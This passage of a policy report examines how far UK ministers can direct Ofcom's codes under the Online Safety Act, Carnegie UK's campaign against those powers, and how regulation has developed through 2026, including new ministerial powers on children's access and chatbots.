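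Parkinson had said that Parliament would always have the final say. Parliament does decide whether a code takes effect, but it cannot use this procedure to restore Ofcom's original wording. If Parliament rejects the revised draft, Ofcom has to prepare another one and send it to the minister, who can direct changes again.

The ban on ordering a particular measure dates from the *Draft Online Safety Bill* of 2021. It stops a minister from ordering Ofcom to include a specific measure in a code, but section 44 does not ban ordering Ofcom to leave one out. A minister with a permitted ground could therefore apparently weaken a code more precisely than they could strengthen it.

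### An example: a weak children's code

Collins described a situation similar to one in which Ofcom submits a draft children's code and the Secretary of State thinks it does too little to keep self-harm content away from teenagers.

Under the 2021 draft, the minister could have said that government policy was to protect teenagers better and ordered Ofcom to make the code reflect that. Ofcom would have chosen the measures, but the minister could have returned the draft until it was strong enough. Parliament would have seen the code only after these exchanges ended, and the code would have passed unless either House objected.

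The 2022 Bill would have allowed much the same order "for reasons of public policy". The main difference is that both Houses would have had to approve the result. Dorries's promised list, if enacted, would have suited a minister who wanted a weaker code better than the minister Collins had imagined. Collins's minister would have needed an exceptional case based on something like public health, while a minister who thought the same code too expensive for companies could have cited "burden to business".

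Under the Act, the minister could not direct Ofcom to change the code just because they thought it too weak. They could argue that self-harm among teenagers is a public health problem serious enough to be exceptional, though a company might challenge that in court. They could instead argue that the draft breaches an international obligation, perhaps under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and then would not need an exceptional reason. Either way, the minister could order stronger protection but could not require a specific age check. They would normally have to publish the direction promptly, and both Houses would have to approve the revised code. The minister could send it back more than once before that vote.

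### Guidance and special circumstances

The other two powers that Carnegie UK wanted to delete stayed in the Act. Woods and colleagues backed amendments from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones to remove both clauses, but the guidance power became section 176 and the special circumstances power section 175.

Ministers defended the guidance power as a way to tell Ofcom and businesses publicly what the government expected. Moylan wanted Parliament to approve the guidance first. Parkinson refused because Ofcom only has to "have regard" to it, and he said governments issue guidance in many other areas without a vote. Carnegie UK had argued in its early 2023 briefing that if ministers can advise Ofcom on its daily work, companies and campaigners have a reason to lobby ministers about that advice. Making the guidance non-binding reduces the reward for lobbying but does not remove it.

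Section 175 kept the features that Carnegie UK had criticised, including the low threshold and the power to single out one company. Ofcom can also require a company that receives a public statement notice to provide information about the threat. Ministers must publish their reasons when they act on health or safety grounds, but not when they act on national security grounds alone. Peers won a stricter test for the codes, but section 175 has no equivalent.

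### What Carnegie UK won and lost

Carnegie UK made its largest gains on the reasons ministers can give for directing Ofcom. The public policy ground and the economic grounds that ministers had wanted in its place were both dropped, and most directions now need an exceptional reason. The charity also gained on openness, since ministers must publish directions when they make them or tell Parliament that they have withheld one. Both Houses must approve most codes changed by direction, although in 2022 ministers had already offered that vote for public policy changes.

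Carnegie UK lost the argument over the nature of the power. Directions are still binding, ministers can repeat them, and Lord Stevenson's plan for published letters never became law. Ministers also kept the guidance and special circumstances powers. The gains matter more for ordinary codes, because ministers can no longer overrule Ofcom just because they prefer a different policy. On terrorism and CSEA, ministers have almost as much freedom to cite national security or public safety as they had in the 2021 draft.

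## Where the two sides disagree, and the record since 2023

Much of the argument over the Bill was about whether ministers would bend Ofcom's codes to their wishes, and whether a published statement of priorities would give them enough influence. Both sides said much less about what has since become the main complaint, that Ofcom does too little by its own choice.

### Whether ministers have used the power

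As of early December 2026, ministers appear to have published neither a direction under section 44 nor a notice that they had withheld one. The codes' route to Parliament also suggests that they issued none. Ofcom published its first illegal content codes on 16 December 2024, and ministers put them before Parliament the next day, according to *OSA regime*, a list of the official documents. Ofcom submitted changes to its children's code in June 2026, and the preamble to its *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) cites only the ordinary procedure.

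Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, laid a larger set of changes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. They amended four codes and added a new one on proactive technology, software that looks for illegal content without needing a complaint first. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) mentioned no direction and called Ofcom "the independent regulator". Much of the package concerns terrorism and child sexual abuse, where the Act gives ministers the most freedom to intervene, so the legal limits alone do not explain why ministers held back.

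The lack of any notice is fairly good evidence that no direction has been issued, because a minister who keeps a direction's contents secret must still announce that it exists. Informal pressure is much harder to detect. Ofcom must consult the Secretary of State while drafting a code, but Part 3 of the Act does not require either side to publish what the minister said.

The November package shows how much can happen at that stage. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), says Ofcom submitted the drafts on 16 November, the same day Murray laid them. A minister who passes on a draft the day it arrives has already decided to accept it, so officials had either settled any differences beforehand or had none. Nothing published so far shows whether Ofcom shaped the drafts to suit the minister.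 Lord Stevenson's plan for published letters would have made that easier to check.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave a small example of informal contact with ministers in October 2026, when Ofcom was finishing a review of its online safety structures, measures and resources. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), he told MPs he would probably need "a first round with the Secretary of State" before discussing the review with them in detail. Such contact is unremarkable for a body asking for more money, and the review is not a code, but MPs will not see what changes in that first round.

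Three years without a direction are also weak evidence of how a future minister would behave in a serious dispute with Ofcom. In 2022, Labour tried to replace the power with letters, but it has left section 44 in place since entering government in July 2024.

The June amendments also gave more weight to a different ministerial power, the "emergency-like" power in section 175 to which Carnegie UK (2023) had objected. Under the amendments, large or high-risk services that children are likely to use should prepare a protocol for a crisis, which Ofcom defines as an extraordinary situation involving a serious threat to public safety. A company that receives a public statement notice under section 175 should take it into account when deciding whether a crisis has begun. By itself, a notice only requires a company to explain itself, but under the amended code it could also help trigger the company's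 emergency measures. The company still makes the decision, and Ofcom's definition of a crisis is stricter than the test in section 175. Ofcom apparently linked the notices to the crisis protocols without any order from a minister.

### Priorities without orders

Ministers first used their milder power, the statement of strategic priorities, on 2 July 2025. The *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has five headings: safety by design, transparency and accountability, agile regulation, inclusivity and resilience, and technology and innovation. Safety by design means building protection into a service from the start instead of relying on removing harmful posts later. Ofcom must have regard to the statement, explain within 40 days what it will do in response, and publish a review each year. Ministers cannot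 normally amend the statement for five years, unless there is a general election or a significant change in policy.

The government described the statement's limits in terms consistent with Carnegie UK's position. It had invited 38 organisations to comment on a draft and received 21 responses. Some respondents wanted the statement to go further, and one asked for specific directions on how Ofcom should handle illegal content. In the UK government's *Government response to draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for online safety* (2025), ministers replied that it was not appropriate to use the statement to make Ofcom use particular powers. They also declined to ask for anything beyond the Act, and they declined to tell Ofcom how to deliver its progress reports because they respected its independence. The final text sometimes comes close to instruction, for example in saying that Ofcom should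 revise its children's codes as new measures emerge, but Ofcom still chooses the measures.

The Online Safety Act Network thinks the statement has had too little effect. The network works with over 70 civil society organisations, campaigners and academics, and has followed Ofcom's implementation of the Act since autumn 2023. Maeve Walsh leads it and Lorna Woods is its principal adviser. Its *Response to the Australian Government’s Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* describes both as integral to Carnegie UK's campaign for a duty of care and draws on that work. The network's views therefore show what two of the campaign's main authors now think, but they are not Carnegie UK's position.

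In early 2025 the Online Safety Act Network asked Ofcom to amend its work plan substantially to reflect the draft statement of priorities. Ofcom answered that the statement was not yet final. A year later, with the statement final, the network complained in its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7* that the new draft plan mentioned growth 17 times but did not mention safety by design. It called Ofcom's formal reply to the statement "a fairly thin collation of things that the regulator was already doing". Ofcom's leaders had told a meeting in January 2026 that the priorities inform everything it does and that the plan was not meant to cover everything. They pointed to a progress report from December 2025, in which the network found one reference to safety by design and none to the statement.

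Counting words in a plan is a poor way to judge what a regulator does. In the statement, ministers described the spread of hateful content after the Southport killings of July 2024 and said companies should understand their risks during a crisis. The June 2026 amendments addressed that problem, although the statement may not have prompted them. The network's better evidence is that Ofcom promised the first transparency reports by the end of 2025 and now expects them in the second quarter of 2027, even though transparency is one of the five priorities.

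The network's complaint that Ofcom's leaders give the priorities "very little regard" is hard to reconcile with what Woods, Perrin and Walsh argued in 2023. They opposed ministerial guidance partly because Ofcom could not ignore something to which it had to "have regard", and Ofcom has the same duty towards the priorities. If the network is right, guidance might have been less of a threat than they feared. However, detailed guidance on Ofcom's daily work would be harder to fit into its existing plans than the priorities, which are five broad aims.

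### The complaint that Ofcom is too cautious

On 3 November 2026, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from four people who had helped shape the Act. Ofcom had recently reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was Secretary of State when the White Paper came out, said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He also partly defended Ofcom, saying that new harms might be multiplying as fast as it dealt with old ones. The Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) is an uncorrected transcript, which the witnesses had not yet had the chance to amend.

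Woods told the peers that she had made assumptions about how far Ofcom would go "without an explicit steer in the legislation", and that these had perhaps proved unfounded. She observed that the codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, both of which the Act specifically mentions. She meant a steer from Parliament, not the ministerial directions she had opposed. But her evidence counts against Carnegie UK's 2021 redraft of the Bill, which would have given Ofcom "complete discretion" in carrying out its functions, because an Ofcom that needs prompting might have done even less under that text.

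Damian Collins thought Ofcom had misread the Act. He argued that section 10 expects platforms to look for illegal content themselves, and that Ofcom's written evidence to the committee denied this. Two weeks later Murray laid the code on proactive technology, in which Ofcom recommends that some services search for previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against more kinds of harm. This brings Ofcom's practice closer to what Collins wanted but does not settle what section 10 means.

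As a minister in 2022, Collins defended ministers' power to direct Ofcom. He now criticises Ofcom's caution, but the final version of the power is narrower and lets ministers do little about it. If he is right about Ofcom, Carnegie UK's success in narrowing the power also made it harder for ministers to correct a real problem.

It is far from certain, though, that ministers would have used a wider power to make the codes stricter. In its draft plan for 2026/27, Ofcom referred to supporting growth "in line with the Government's growth agenda". In a March presentation, Walsh (2026) listed both a regulatory emphasis on growth and innovation and Ofcom's "narrow, cautious approach" among the emerging problems. Some of Ofcom's caution may therefore reflect what the government wanted.

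None of these witnesses was neutral. Wright and Woods both acknowledged a possible bias towards a law they had helped to design, and designers find it easier to blame a law's implementation than its design. Woods also warned that the regime was still hard to judge because enforcement was only beginning.

The network published a ten-point plan "for Government" in January 2026. Graham Smith, who writes about internet law, mentions it among proposals for changing the Act (Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*), so it seems to ask ministers to take amendments to Parliament, the kind of steer Woods had described. When an MP or peer asked about the plan in March, Narayan said only that the government regularly engages with groups such as the network.

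In May the network and its allies asked for more. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* (2026) reported that 44 organisations wanted ministers to adopt a ready-made safety by design code and "direct Ofcom to include it alongside its other codes". The code would require companies to test products before launch, keep children's accounts private by default and turn off features such as autoplay unless users chose them.

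Ministers could hardly use section 44 for that, because a direction cannot require a particular measure. They would probably need new legislation, and the campaigners also asked them to amend the Act. Even so, Walsh and Woods's network now wants a minister to impose a code on Ofcom, which their own 2019 draft bill would not have allowed.

Ministers have grown impatient too. *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the Culture Secretary, whose department is now responsible for online safety, wanted a "very active interventionist state" to police the online world.

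In written evidence to the Lords, which Smith quotes, Ofcom attributes part of the delay to its legal duties. It has to consult, base decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond before it decides. Carnegie UK wanted most of these duties. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had to write the codes before it could enforce them, and that it would not take "stupid" risks in important legal cases. He said Meta alone had sued it three times.

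Ofcom also wants stronger powers. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested changes to the court orders that can cut off a site's income or block it in the UK. Ofcom can currently seek an order only while a site is breaking the rules, so a site can avoid one by blocking UK users, then easily return later. Griffiths also suggested letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. These changes would help with sites that evade enforcement, but they would not address the complaint that Ofcom could write stronger codes under existing law.

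### Whether any regulator should write the rules

Smith thinks the trouble began when Parliament chose what he calls "regulation by regulator". People subject to a law should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires of them. A general duty is too broad to allow this, so a regulator has to fill in the detail, in this case through dozens of documents. A regulator with that much discretion needs safeguards, such as duties to consult, which slow it down. Supporters then demand more powers and clearer instructions, and Smith expects the law to keep swinging between flexibility and prescription.

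His objection would apply even if no minister ever contacted Ofcom, because Ofcom would have just as much discretion without ministers' involvement. It also concerns users, whose freedom of expression is at stake when a company removes posts to comply with its duties. The Act also covers far more than the large platforms that dominate the debate. The government estimated that 100,000 providers worldwide would be in scope, including 25,000 in the UK, of which 80% had fewer than ten employees.

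The main argument on the other side, which Wright gave the peers and had heard from Woods and Perrin when he was in office, is that a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. That is a good reason for Parliament not to fix every measure in an Act. The codes also meet part of Smith's concern about certainty, since the Act requires their measures to be clear and detailed. But Woods's own evidence gives Smith some support, because if Ofcom has acted mainly where Parliament was specific, the broad duties have achieved less than she and Perrin hoped.

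### New powers to make rules directly

The *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers write some of the detail themselves. It adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that keep children below a chosen age off specified services or away from specified features. The regulations can limit daily use, set permitted hours, restrict contact with strangers and spell out the steps companies must take. Ofcom must provide any research or advice the minister requests for this purpose, by the minister's deadline if reasonably practicable, and then publish its advice.

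Nandy plans to bar under-16s from platforms including TikTok, YouTube and Instagram from March 2027. On 29 October 2026 Ofcom published recommendations on how companies can check whether someone is 16, to inform the government's plan, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained that the Act missed chatbots that draw only on their own model and do not let users share content. Another new power lets ministers bring these services into the Act by regulation and give them duties to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content.

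Ministers can use either power without directing Ofcom. Section 214A goes further than section 44 because it lets a minister put a particular measure into law. It is also more open, because the regulations are public and both Houses must approve them, although neither can amend them. This meets Julian Knight's demand for democratic accountability better than an order to rewrite a draft code does.

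Woods still objected while the two powers were going through Parliament. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), she said that ministers were in effect introducing a third of the Online Safety Act. She also thought that new rules could end up "warped" if they were fitted into unrelated bills, with chatbot rules covering illegal content but not addiction or mental health. Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, said that letting "the minister of the day" amend the Act would damage trust in it. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, thought the approach was not dramatically new, since ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulation.

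Carnegie UK's *The role of the state* had already called the amount of law-making the Bill left to ministers "worrying for independent regulation". Section 214A lets ministers decide how services must protect children, the kind of decision Carnegie UK had wanted to leave to Ofcom.
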